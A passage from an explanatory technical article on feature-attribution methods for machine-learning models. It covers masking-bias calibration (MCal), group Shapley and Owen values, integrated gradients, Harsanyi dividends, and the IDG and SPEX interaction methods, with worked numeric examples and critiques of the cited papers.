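4. Repeat this for each level of masking, such as 10% or 20% of the features.
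5. When LIME or SHAP runs the model on a masked input, apply the correction for the nearest level.

The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. It is also small, since a classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers for each level of masking.

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets with three models. ViT-B16, a vision transformer, classified brain scans, chest X-rays (CheXpert) and breast tissue images (BreakHis), with black patches replacing the missing parts of an image. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, answered exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, with "UNKWORDS" replacing missing words. XGBoost, a model made of decision trees, made predictions from three tables (PhysioNet, Breast Cancer and Cardiotocography), with column means replacing missing values.

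They measured the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ p_masked(c) · log[p_masked(c) / p_original(c)]

The sum runs over the classes c, and it is 0 if masking leaves the class frequencies unchanged. If a model went from predicting tumours half of the time to 20% of the time (invented figures), the bias would be about 0.19. These are the results for two of the datasets:

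| Treatment | Chest X-rays | Breast Cancer table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| A different replacement | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| Built-in handling of missing inputs | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Retraining on masked inputs | 0.027 | 0.0057 |
| MCal | 0.0088 | 0.00002 |

MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets, and retraining had the lowest on the brain scans. The third row is surprising given Jain and colleagues' results. Its X-ray figure comes from a transformer modified to ignore the missing patches, much as they had recommended, but the bias barely fell. XGBoost accepts blank entries by design, but using them doubled the bias on the Breast Cancer dataset. Evidently, a model that can run with missing inputs doesn't always handle them well.

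The comparison between MCal and retraining is less one-sided than the table suggests, because MCal used a separate correction for each level of masking, while a single retrained model handled all of them. When MCal used the same correction for all levels, it usually did worse than retraining.

The measure is also limited to overall class frequencies, so it would not detect a model that kept the same proportion of tumour diagnoses but gave them to the wrong patients. Some change in predictions is legitimate, since a classifier should become less confident of a tumour when the tumour is hidden. MCal is trained to reproduce the original prediction whatever the mask covers, so it could in principle reduce this drop in confidence as well.

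Sridhar and colleagues did check the explanations for the brain scans, and found that after calibration, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were better at preserving the prediction on their own. This is encouraging, but MCal is trained to preserve predictions on masked inputs, so some improvement was likely even without better rankings. The scores also describe the model with MCal's correction, so they apply to the original model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

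### Checking the result against several references

Since every replacement can mislead, an analyst should repeat the attribution with several that have different weaknesses and change nothing else. Four solid colours all add hard edges, so agreement among them is weak evidence. For an image, a solid colour, a blur and patches from other photographs would be a better set. For a table, the analyst could use the column means, sampled rows and an estimate of the conditional version.

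Here is how this might look for the heron photograph from the first section, with invented scores:

| Group | Grey | Blur | Patches from other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Reeds | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Water | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The totals vary with the reference, so it is better to compare rankings than raw scores. The analyst can report that the bird ranks first under every reference. The blur reverses the order of the reeds and the water, so the analyst should report that order as unresolved and name the blur as the reference that reversed it. With only three groups, some agreement will occur by chance. Three random rankings would all put the same group first one time in nine. With many groups, the analyst can compare the overlap between the top-ranked groups with the overlap between random selections, as Jain and colleagues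 did.

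## Computing a score for each group

Once an analyst has chosen the groups and decided how to replace absent ones, the value function gives a number for every combination of groups. The analyst then turns those numbers into one score per group.

Here is an invented example. A network estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and the patient's age. The groups are the lung area of the image (L), a marking that one scanner prints in the corner (M), and age (A). The marking could be a shortcut, for instance if that scanner stands in the ward with the sickest patients. For one patient, the value function is:

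| Groups present | v |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| L | 0.30 |
| M | 0.50 |
| A | 0.10 |
| L and M | 0.90 |
| L and A | 0.40 |
| M and A | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The scores have to explain a rise of 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90.

### Removing a group and adding it alone

The simplest score is the drop in output when the analyst removes one group and keeps the others:

removal(G) = v(all groups) − v(all groups except G)

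This gives 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for the lungs, 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 for the marking, and 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 for age. This score is the right one for someone who plans to remove a group. If the hospital starts cropping the marking out of its images, and cropping has the same effect as substituting the reference values, this patient's predicted probability will fall by 0.50.

The opposite approach is to start with nothing and add one group:

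alone(G) = v(G) − v(none)

The lungs now score 0.20, the marking 0.40, and age 0. Each score is how much the group raises the prediction on its own.

Neither set of scores is complete. The scores should total 0.80, but the removal scores total 0.90 and the scores from adding each group alone total 0.60. The totals differ because the lungs and the marking reinforce each other. Together they raise the output by 0.80, but separately they raise it by only 0.20 and 0.40. The scores from adding each group alone leave out the extra 0.20, whereas the removal scores include all of it for the lungs and half of it again for the marking.

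Both methods also give age a score of 0, because neither tests the effect of adding age when the lungs are present and the marking is absent. In that case, adding age raises the output from 0.30 to 0.40.

### Permuting a group across a dataset

The X-ray scores concern one patient. To find out how much a model relies on a group in general, an analyst can permute the group's values across a dataset. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define the score as

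permutation(G) = E[loss with G shuffled] − E[loss with the original data]

where the loss is a measure of error and E is an average over the data. The analyst shuffles all the columns in the group together and averages the result over several random shuffles.

Shuffling the columns together keeps the relationships within the group intact. For example, the two door sensors from the first section always agree and read "open" in 30% of the records. Shuffling them together raises the error rate by 0.42, while shuffling them separately raises it by about 0.50, because many records then contain conflicting sensor readings, which never occur in the real data.

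A group can determine the prediction for one patient and still get a low permutation score. If only 5% of X-rays carry the marking, shuffling adds or removes it in about 9.5% of them. The error rate therefore can't rise by more than 0.095, even if the marking determines the prediction every time it appears. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut should also score individual predictions.

Au and colleagues compared permutation with retraining. They generated 1,000 records with three groups of ten features. Group 2 was a nearly exact copy of group 1, and group 3 was independent of both. The signal behind the first two groups had twice as large a coefficient in the outcome as the signal behind group 3. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard model that is not a deep network, and scored the groups in several ways. The scores are changes in squared error:

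| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 (near-copy) | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle this group | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Keep this group and shuffle the rest | 6.04 | 5.90 | 1.76 |
| Retrain without this group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Retrain with only this group | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

The second row shows the improvement over shuffling everything, and the last row shows the improvement over always predicting the mean. The 0.58 is very uncertain because its standard deviation across ten rounds of testing was 1.01.

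Shuffling either copy greatly reduces the trained model's performance because the model uses both. Retraining without one copy doesn't reduce performance, because the new model can get the same information from the other. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a measurement should therefore look at the retraining scores. But those scores describe new models, so they can't show what the existing model relies on.

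Au and colleagues recommend permutation when the groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it takes less computation, and retraining when they are correlated, because shuffling then creates unrealistic records. For a deep network, the difference in computation can be huge. Shuffling each of five groups ten times over 1,000 records takes 50,000 runs of the model, which is often manageable, while retraining requires at least one full training run per group.

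### Group Shapley values

A group Shapley value is a group's average added effect over all the orders in which the groups could be introduced. With three groups there are six orders. This table shows how much each group adds to the X-ray prediction in each of them:

| Order | Lungs | Marking | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M, A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| L, A, M | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| M, L, A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
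| M, A, L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A, L, M | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A, M, L | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.317** | **0.467** | **0.017** |

In the second row, for example, the lungs raise the output from 0.10 to 0.30, age raises it to 0.40, and the marking raises it to 0.90. Every row adds up to 0.80 because every order starts at 0.10 with no groups and ends at 0.90 with all of them, so the averages also add up to 0.80. Age now gets a small positive score from the one order in which it changes the output.

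The scores divide the whole 0.80 among the groups. They don't predict the effect of any particular change. For example, cropping out the marking would lower the output by 0.50, although the marking's score is 0.467.

Many orders share the same step, so it is quicker to sum over subsets. With g groups, the formula is

φ(G) = Σ w(S) · [v(S and G) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of groups that leaves out G. The weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the groups in S come before G:

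w(S) = |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g!

Here |S| is the number of groups in S, and the exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. With three groups, the weight is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if it contains one group, and 1/3 if it contains two. The score for the lungs is 0.20/3 + (0.40 + 0.30)/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.317, as before.

The weight also equals 1/g times the reciprocal of a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose |S| groups from the other g − 1. Zhou and colleagues print the coefficient instead of its reciprocal. For three features with one already present, their formula gives 2/3 instead of 1/6, and the X-ray scores would add up to 1.70. This may only be a misprint, but anyone who programs the method from the printed formula will get wrong scores. Checking completeness would reveal the mistake.

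The Shapley value is the only score with all of these properties:

- The scores are complete.
- Two groups with the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A group that never changes the output gets 0.
- The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

These properties make the Shapley value a principled way to divide a total, but they don't guarantee that each score agrees with the effect of removal. *Dimensions of Power* gives a counterexample with three features. The output is 1 when only the first is present, 1 when only the second and third are present, and 0 for every other combination. All three Shapley values are 0 because the positive and negative effects cancel. Yet removing the first feature from the full set raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley and removal scores are only certain to have the same sign if adding a feature always raises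 the output. An analyst who intends to act on a Shapley score should therefore compute the removal score as well.

### Grouping before or after scoring

An analyst can compute a Shapley score for a group either by treating each group as a single unit from the start, as in the X-ray example, or by scoring every feature separately and adding up the members' scores. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls the second method "trivial" because it scores the features without using the groups.

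In a made-up example, a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. When the features are added one at a time, the last one raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature is last in two of the six possible orders, so each scores 1/3. If features 1 and 2 form a group, adding their scores gives the group 2/3. But if the analyst groups them before computing scores, there are only two units, the pair and feature 3. Each is last in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2.

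The summed score is higher because the pair counts as two of three necessary features, whereas in the group score it counts as one of two necessary units. Splitting a feature into several columns would raise the summed score without changing what the model does, which is a reason to group columns before scoring when their number is arbitrary.

Au and colleagues show which effects cause the difference. The Shapley value divides an effect that requires several features together into equal shares. If the effect requires only two features, one in each of two groups, each group gets half under either method. The two methods can differ only when an effect involves at least three features and spans more than one group.

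Jullum and colleagues proved that the two methods agree under two conditions:

1. **The model is additive across groups.** Its output is a sum of terms, each of which uses features from only one group.
2. **The groups are independent.** The features in one group carry no information about those in another.

Under these conditions, a group adds the same amount no matter which other groups are present, so removing it, adding it alone and computing its Shapley value all give the same score. The X-ray model does not meet these conditions, because the lungs score 0.40 when removed and 0.20 when added alone.

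The second condition is necessary for the proof because Jullum and colleagues use the conditional value function, which fills in absent features according to the ones present. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ and x₃, but all three are always identical. The average output is 0, and the output to explain is 1. Knowing any one feature reveals x₁, so v is 1 whenever at least one feature is present. Each feature scores 1/3 separately, so the scores of the first two sum to 2/3, but those two score 1/2 when treated as one group. The model is additive, so all of the difference comes from the dependence between the groups.

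Real models rarely meet either condition, so Jullum and colleagues ran simulations to see how much this matters. They generated ten features with correlations from 0 to 0.9 and divided them into three or five groups. For 100 test points, they measured the average gap between the two kinds of group score. They knew the true distribution of the features, so the gap could not come from a poor estimate of it.

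In linear models, the gap grew as the correlation increased. It was generally larger with three groups than with five, perhaps because each group had more members. Multiplying pairs of features from different groups didn't widen the gap, which fits the algebra above. Another experiment fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small when the correlation between groups was small, so strongly correlated features add little to the gap if they share a group.

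One of their models, which had curved interactions between pairs of features in different groups, had a large gap even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because each of those effects involves only two features, so either method should split it equally, and the gap should be 0 apart from sampling error. The estimates used 1,000 random samples, which may have been too few for such a model, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The result is therefore not good evidence that interactions between pairs make the two methods differ.

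### Three uses of groupShapley

Jullum and colleagues use the name groupShapley for the method of grouping features before computing Shapley values. For the car insurance example from the section on choosing groups, they trained a random forest that averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Its average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. With three groups, they needed only eight values of v for each driver.

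The track record significantly raised the predicted probability for a 37-year-old father with a recent claim, a revoked licence and ten penalty points. All three groups lowered it for a 50-year-old woman who drove a minivan and had no previous claims. These scores are easy to understand and match what an insurer would expect, which makes the method convenient. But the example doesn't show that the method is accurate, because nobody knows the correct scores for the forest.

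Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, in *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, also applied the method to a model that used gene activity to distinguish patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people. They sorted 4,834 genes into 23 sets known to biologists. Because 23 groups have more than 8 million combinations, they sampled 5,000 and accepted some error. The group scores differed between patients with Crohn's disease and those with ulcerative colitis, the two forms of the disease, although the model hadn't been trained to tell them apart. The comparison covered just 27 people, and the scores don't show why the two diseases differ.

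Their third example used a deep network that predicted whether a bank customer would default on a mortgage from a year of daily account balances. They divided the year into quarters. To fill in an absent quarter, they took the same quarter from other customers' accounts and adjusted it so that the ends joined up with the rest of the year. For one fictitious customer, the balance fluctuated widely in the first quarter and fell steadily in the last two. According to the scores, the steady fall had raised the predicted risk the most, though a person looking at the graph might easily have blamed the fluctuations.

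### Owen values

The Owen value divides a group's score among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the Owen value is calculated like the Shapley value, except that it only counts orders in which each group's members are consecutive.

In the model that requires three features, with features 1 and 2 grouped, four of the six orders qualify:

| Order | Feature that adds the 1 |
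|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Features 1 and 2 each score 1/4, and feature 3 scores 1/2. The scores of features 1 and 2 add up to 1/2, the same score the pair gets as a single unit.

As a formula, the Owen value has one weight for the order of the groups and another for the order of the members:

ω(i) = Σ Σ w(T) · w(K) · [v(T, K and i) − v(T and K)]

T runs over sets of whole groups other than i's, and K runs over subsets of the other members of i's group. Both weights have the same form as the Shapley weight above. The first replaces g with the number of groups and |S| with |T|, while the second replaces g with the number of members in i's group and |S| with |K|. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* notes that the Owen value equals the Shapley value if every group has only one member.

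Suppose that the hospital groups the lungs and the marking together as "image" and keeps age separate. The orders L, A, M and M, A, L no longer count, because age comes between the two parts of the image. The averages over the other four orders are 0.325 for the lungs, 0.475 for the marking and 0 for age. Age's score falls from 0.017 to 0 because age had an effect in only one order, which is now excluded. The scores still add up to 0.80, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal that age had an effect.

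The grouping can also break the rule that features with equal effects get equal scores. In the model that requires three features, all three are equally necessary, but feature 3 gets twice the score of either of the others because it is alone in its group. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists five properties that define the Owen value: completeness, additivity, a score of 0 for any feature with no effect, symmetry between members of the same group, and symmetry between whole groups.

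Zhou and colleagues claim that four properties are enough to define the Owen value, but they leave out symmetry between groups. Without it, other methods also satisfy the four properties. For instance, a method could always add the pair before feature 3, which would give feature 3 the whole value of 1. This omission weakens their argument that the Owen value is the only solution, but doesn't affect the Owen value itself.

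The corresponding score for hierarchies with more than two levels is the Winter value, from game theory. In 2022, *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* noted that the Winter value had not yet received attention in machine learning. Zhou and colleagues have since used a multi-level formula in O-Shap.

### Integrated gradients over a group

All the scores so far treat each group as either present or absent. Integrated gradients instead changes every feature gradually from its reference value to its actual value. The score for feature i is

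IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x

where ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for that feature. In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced points on the line between the reference input and the actual input.
2. Compute the gradient of the output at each point.
3. Average the gradients for each feature and multiply by the feature's total change.
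4. Add up the scores of the features in each group.

For the model that multiplies three features, with all of them at 1 and a reference of 0, every feature equals α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The gradient for each feature is then α², which averages 1/3 between 0 and 1. Four points, one at the middle of each quarter of the line, give an average of 0.328, so the three scores add up to 0.984 instead of 1. An analyst can use this shortfall to decide whether to add more points. With enough points the scores become complete, because adding up the gradients along a path recovers the total change in the output.

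Integrated gradients gives features 1 and 2 a combined score of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for the group Shapley value. The score is the same whether the analyst groups the features before or after scoring. If a single variable moved both features along the line from the baseline to the input, the gradient with respect to that variable would be the sum of their separate effects, so the group would still score 2/3. Integrated gradients is therefore a poor choice for someone who wants the pair to count as one unit.

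The eight values in the X-ray table are not enough to compute integrated gradients, because the calculation uses images in which the lungs and the marking are partly faded in. The network may never have seen such images in training. The method also requires a gradient, so it doesn't work with a random forest.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that common operations, such as taking a maximum, can leave a neural network without a gradient at some points. Suppose the door model outputs the larger of its two sensor readings. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the readings are always equal, so the separate gradients are undefined at every point. Software might give all the credit to one sensor or split it equally, depending on a programming convention. If the two sensors share a group, the group scores 1 either way.

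Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients has a mathematical justification. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* shows that only methods based on paths always satisfy a set of properties that includes completeness and the rule that networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. Adding a symmetry requirement leads to the straight-line path, which integrated gradients uses. Sarpong and Commey caution that each such proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance. The proofs are a good reason to prefer the straight line to other paths, but they don't show that a path is the right way to represent missing features.

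### What the scores cost

The cost depends mainly on how many combinations the analyst has to evaluate. For one prediction with 50 features in five groups of ten, the exact numbers are:

| Score | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Removing each group | 6 |
| Adding each group alone | 6 |
| Group Shapley values | 32 |
| Owen values | 81,792 |
| Shapley values for single features | about 1.1 quadrillion |

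These figures assume a single reference input. If v averages over 100 sampled rows, each combination takes 100 runs of the model.

When there are too many combinations to evaluate, an analyst can sample orders at random and average the results. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* develops this approach for scoring both whole groups and their members. Halving the typical sampling error takes about four times as many samples. Integrated gradients requires one gradient calculation per point on the line, and each calculation covers every feature at once. For a large image, it is therefore often the only practical method of the three that give complete scores for single features.

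### Whole-group scores or Owen values

*Dimensions of Power* illustrates the choice with a model that detects bank fraud. Three of its inputs describe the login: a location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN (which hides the user's location). Together they suggest that someone else may have taken over the account. The other inputs include the size of the transaction and whether it took place at an odd hour.

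If the bank only wants to know how much the suspicious login contributed, a group Shapley value is enough. If an investigator also needs to know how much the VPN and the foreign address each contributed, the Owen value can divide the credit between them while still treating the login as one source of evidence. Ordinary Shapley values are appropriate if each signal is meaningful on its own and the bank has no reason to group the login signals. The guide recommends whole-group scores only when the group is a real unit that people would interpret or remove together.

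It also warns against comparing scores from different partitions, because changing the groups changes the calculation. In the X-ray example, the lungs score 0.317 on their own and 0.325 as part of the image. The higher score doesn't show that the lungs mattered more, since the patient, the network and the prediction are the same in both cases.

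## Measuring what groups do together

In the X-ray example, the lungs and the scanner's marking together raise the predicted probability of pneumonia by 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra part is an interaction. For two groups, the formula is

interaction(L, M) = v(L and M) − v(L) − v(M) + v(none)

which gives 0.90 − 0.30 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.20. A positive interaction means that the groups reinforce each other. A negative one means that their effects overlap, as with the two door sensors.

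### The Harsanyi dividend

Three groups can have a joint effect that no pair of them accounts for. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, extends the formula to sets of any size:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

T runs over every subset of S, including the empty set and S itself. The result is what remains of the set's effect after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. These are the dividends for the X-ray:

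| Set | Dividend |
|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.20 |
| Marking | 0.40 |
| Age | 0 |
| Lungs and marking | 0.20 |
| Lungs and age | 0.10 |
| Marking and age | 0 |
| All three | −0.10 |

The values add up to 0.80, the whole rise in the prediction. The last two nonzero values offset each other, because age adds 0.10 when the lungs are present but the marking cancels that effect.

The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set. The lungs get 0.20 + 0.20/2 + 0.10/2 − 0.10/3 = 0.317, as in the previous section. Once the dividends are split up in this way, nobody can recover them from the scores. Here are three invented models with both inputs at 1 and a reference of 0:

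| Model | Shapley value of each input | Interaction | Output after removing one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2 | −1 | 1 |

The scores are identical, but removing one input halves the first model's output, reduces the second's to zero and leaves the third's unchanged. Someone who plans to remove a group needs to know which of these cases applies.

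An interaction can also depend on which other groups are present. With age included, the interaction between the lungs and the marking is 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.10 instead of 0.20. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of scores that take a weighted average of the interaction over all such contexts. One of these, the Shapley interaction index, gives the pair 0.15. The Shapley–Taylor index, which divides the three-way dividend among the pairs so that the scores still add up to the full total, gives 0.167. An analyst who reports an interaction should therefore name the index.

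The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers work in log-odds before converting to a probability. If the lungs and the marking had simply added their effects in log-odds, the joint probability would have been about 0.79, and the formula would still have shown an interaction of 0.09. The conversion to probabilities could therefore account for nearly half of the 0.20, but not the rest, because the pair also has a positive interaction in log-odds (0.85).

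### Integrated Directional Gradients

With three groups, an analyst can compute every dividend from eight outputs. A sentence has far more possible sets of words, and most of them, such as the first and fourth words together, aren't meaningful units. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021, *Integrated Directional Gradients*) therefore restrict the calculation to a hierarchy of meaningful groups. Their problem is to assign an importance score to every set of features, given an input, a reference input and a family of meaningful groups. The family must include each single feature and the set of all features. Their paper writes the score as v(S), but we use I(S) to avoid confusion with the model's output.

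They require the score to satisfy eight axioms, which amount to these rules:

- Importance is never negative, and the empty set has none.
- Adding features to a group never lowers its importance.
- Two groups with no members in common are at least as important together as the sum of their separate scores.
- A feature that changes the output by itself has a positive score, and so does every group containing it.
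- A feature that can never change the output scores 0 and adds nothing to any group.
- Two interchangeable features with the same values and the same place in the hierarchy add the same amount to any group.
- Networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

The third rule is a strange requirement for a measure of interaction because it rules out redundancy. The two door sensors have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and no score that obeys the rule can show this. Sikdar and colleagues defend their first few axioms by analogy to games, where a player who would do harm can choose to do nothing, but words in a sentence don't make choices.

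The method, IDG for short, works from a parse tree:

1. Take the groups from the tree: words, phrases and the whole sentence. Below the words are tokens, and below those are the numbers that represent each token in the network.
2. Compute the network's gradient along the line from the reference to the input, as for integrated gradients.
3. For each group, find the slope of the output in the direction that changes only that group's features, and average it along the line. This is the group's raw score.
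4. Take the absolute values of the raw scores and divide them by their total, so that they add up to 1. The paper calls the results dividends, but they are not Harsanyi dividends, so "shares" is a clearer name.
5. Compute I(S) by adding the group's share to the shares of all the meaningful groups inside it.

Sikdar and colleagues illustrate this with a film review, "Frenetic but not really funny", which the language model XLNet correctly classified as negative. The single words score 0.269 for "Frenetic", 0.137 for "but", 0.165 for "not", 0.099 for "really" and 0.189 for "funny". The full stop scores 0.138, more than "really". The larger groups have these scores:

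| Group | Score | Sum of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic but | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| really funny | 0.289 | 0.288 |
| not really funny | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Frenetic but not really funny | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| The sentence with its full stop | 1.0 | 0.999 |

Each phrase's score equals the sum of its parts' scores to within about 0.001. If "not" changes the effect of "really funny", the scores barely show it. One likely reason is that XLNet represents each token with 768 numbers, each of which gets its own share of the total. Thousands of these tiny shares take up nearly all of the total and leave little for the phrases.

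### A test of IDG

The problem goes deeper than the number of features. The following derivation is made here from the paper's formulas and does not appear in the paper. The slope in a group's direction is the sum of its members' gradients, each multiplied by that feature's change and divided by the length of the whole group's change. Averaged along the line, this becomes

raw(S) = (sum of the members' integrated gradients) / (length of the group's input change)

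where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. So a group's raw score contains nothing about the network beyond what the integrated gradients of its single features already contain.

Take x₁ + x₂ and x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The group's change has length √2. For the sum, each feature has an integrated gradient of 1, so the raw scores are 1, 1 and 2/√2 = 1.414. For the product, each has an integrated gradient of 1/2, so the raw scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.707. Dividing by the totals gives the same shares for both models:

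| Model | x₁ | x₂ | The pair | Harsanyi dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 | 1 |

The pair's share is supposed to measure the importance of the interaction, but the sum gets the same share as the product despite having no interaction. The redundant model x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ also gets 0.293 for each feature and 0.414 for the pair. IDG therefore can't distinguish reinforcement from redundancy, or either of them from plain addition.

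It also breaks one of its own axioms, that an irrelevant feature should add nothing. Suppose the model is just x₁, so x₂ never affects the output. At the same input and reference, I is 0.586 for x₁ alone and 1 for the pair. The paper's proof assumes that the raw score stays the same when an irrelevant feature joins a group, but here it falls from 1 to 0.707 because the length of the change grows. Even if the raw score stayed the same, the pair would get a share of its own, and the value of I for the pair would include that share.

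Sikdar and colleagues trained XLNet and BERT models on three sets of reviews and looked for sentences with negations. For one film review, they report that the colours in their diagram turn from positive to negative when a critical clause follows "Though everything might be literate and smart". The colour shows the sign of the raw score, which is the sign of the summed integrated gradients, so it would change in the same way if the second clause simply outweighed the first. They chose not to run numerical tests because, they argued, such tests feed the network unfamiliar inputs. That concern is fair, but two short formulas were enough to reveal this fault without a trained network.

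IDG followed several other attempts to score interactions, including Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020. In Sikdar and colleagues' comparison, Archipelago has all four properties that define the Shapley value but fails the axioms that forbid negative importance and redundancy. Given the case of the door sensors, failing those axioms is only a weak objection to Archipelago.

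### SPEX

Harsanyi dividends distinguish the cases that IDG confuses, but their number doubles with each extra feature. Older methods consider only pairs or triples but compute all of them, which in practice restricts these methods to short inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) searches for the few large interactions instead. One of its examples is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" separately for the positive sentiment, whereas SPEX credits the two words together.

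SPEX describes the network's response to masking as a sum of Fourier terms:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T)

The sum runs over all sets of features T, and |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that are present. Each term adds F(T) when that number is even and subtracts it when it is odd. For the lungs and the marking, with age absent, F(T) is 0.45 for the empty set, −0.15 for the lungs, −0.25 for the marking and 0.05 for the pair. With both present, the two single-feature values are subtracted, so the output is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.90. The pair's value is a quarter of the interaction of 0.20.

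In general, a short formula converts Fourier terms into dividends or Shapley values. Kang and colleagues prefer to search for Fourier terms because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the terms. A dividend for five features adds and subtracts 32 separate outputs, so their errors can build up.

The algorithm finds the large terms without listing all the candidates:

1. **Choose the masks.** SPEX picks a structured set of 256 masks, runs the network on each and transforms the outputs. The structure sorts all the Fourier terms into 256 bins, and the transform gives the total of each bin. SPEX does this with three different random sets.
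2. **Repeat with shifts.** It switches a chosen selection of features in every mask, from hidden to visible or the reverse, and runs the network again. A term changes sign if it contains an odd number of the switched features.
3. **Decode the members.** If one large term dominates a bin, the changes of sign in the bin's total identify the features in that term. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, a tool for repairing garbled messages in digital communication. The decoder can therefore tolerate some wrong signs caused by the smaller terms.
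4. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each term it finds from the bins that contain it. This may leave another large term on its own, which SPEX can then decode.

The result is a formula of perhaps a hundred terms that predicts the network's output for any mask. The number of runs grows slowly with the length of the input. For its main setting, SPEX lists 16,128 runs for inputs of 8 to 11 features and 43,008 for inputs of 974 to 1,992. When there are few groups, computing every dividend exactly takes fewer runs. Fourteen groups, for example, have 16,384 combinations, while SPEX lists 21,504 runs for an input of that size.

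Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A DistilBERT model classified 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 from DROP, which involve counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks.

For each input, they hid random features 10,000 times and checked how well each explanation predicted the output. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The last column shows the best of the methods that compute every interaction up to a fixed size:

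| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | Every interaction up to a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Too slow |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | Too slow |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Too slow |

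On inputs short enough for both, SPEX predicts about as well as the methods in the last column, so its main advantage over them is speed. On longer inputs, it clearly predicts better than LIME, which leaves out interactions. SHAP often scored below 0, but Shapley values are designed to divide a total, not to predict the output for random masks.

The interactions can also suggest a specific fault. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the lowest scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", a combination that resembles the famous version of the puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been over-fitted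 to that version. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only those four words.

They did test a similar lead in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which also failed the puzzle. Many words in an irrelevant sentence about stretching had negative scores, and removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The sentence caused some of the errors, but most remained without it.

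### ProxySPEX

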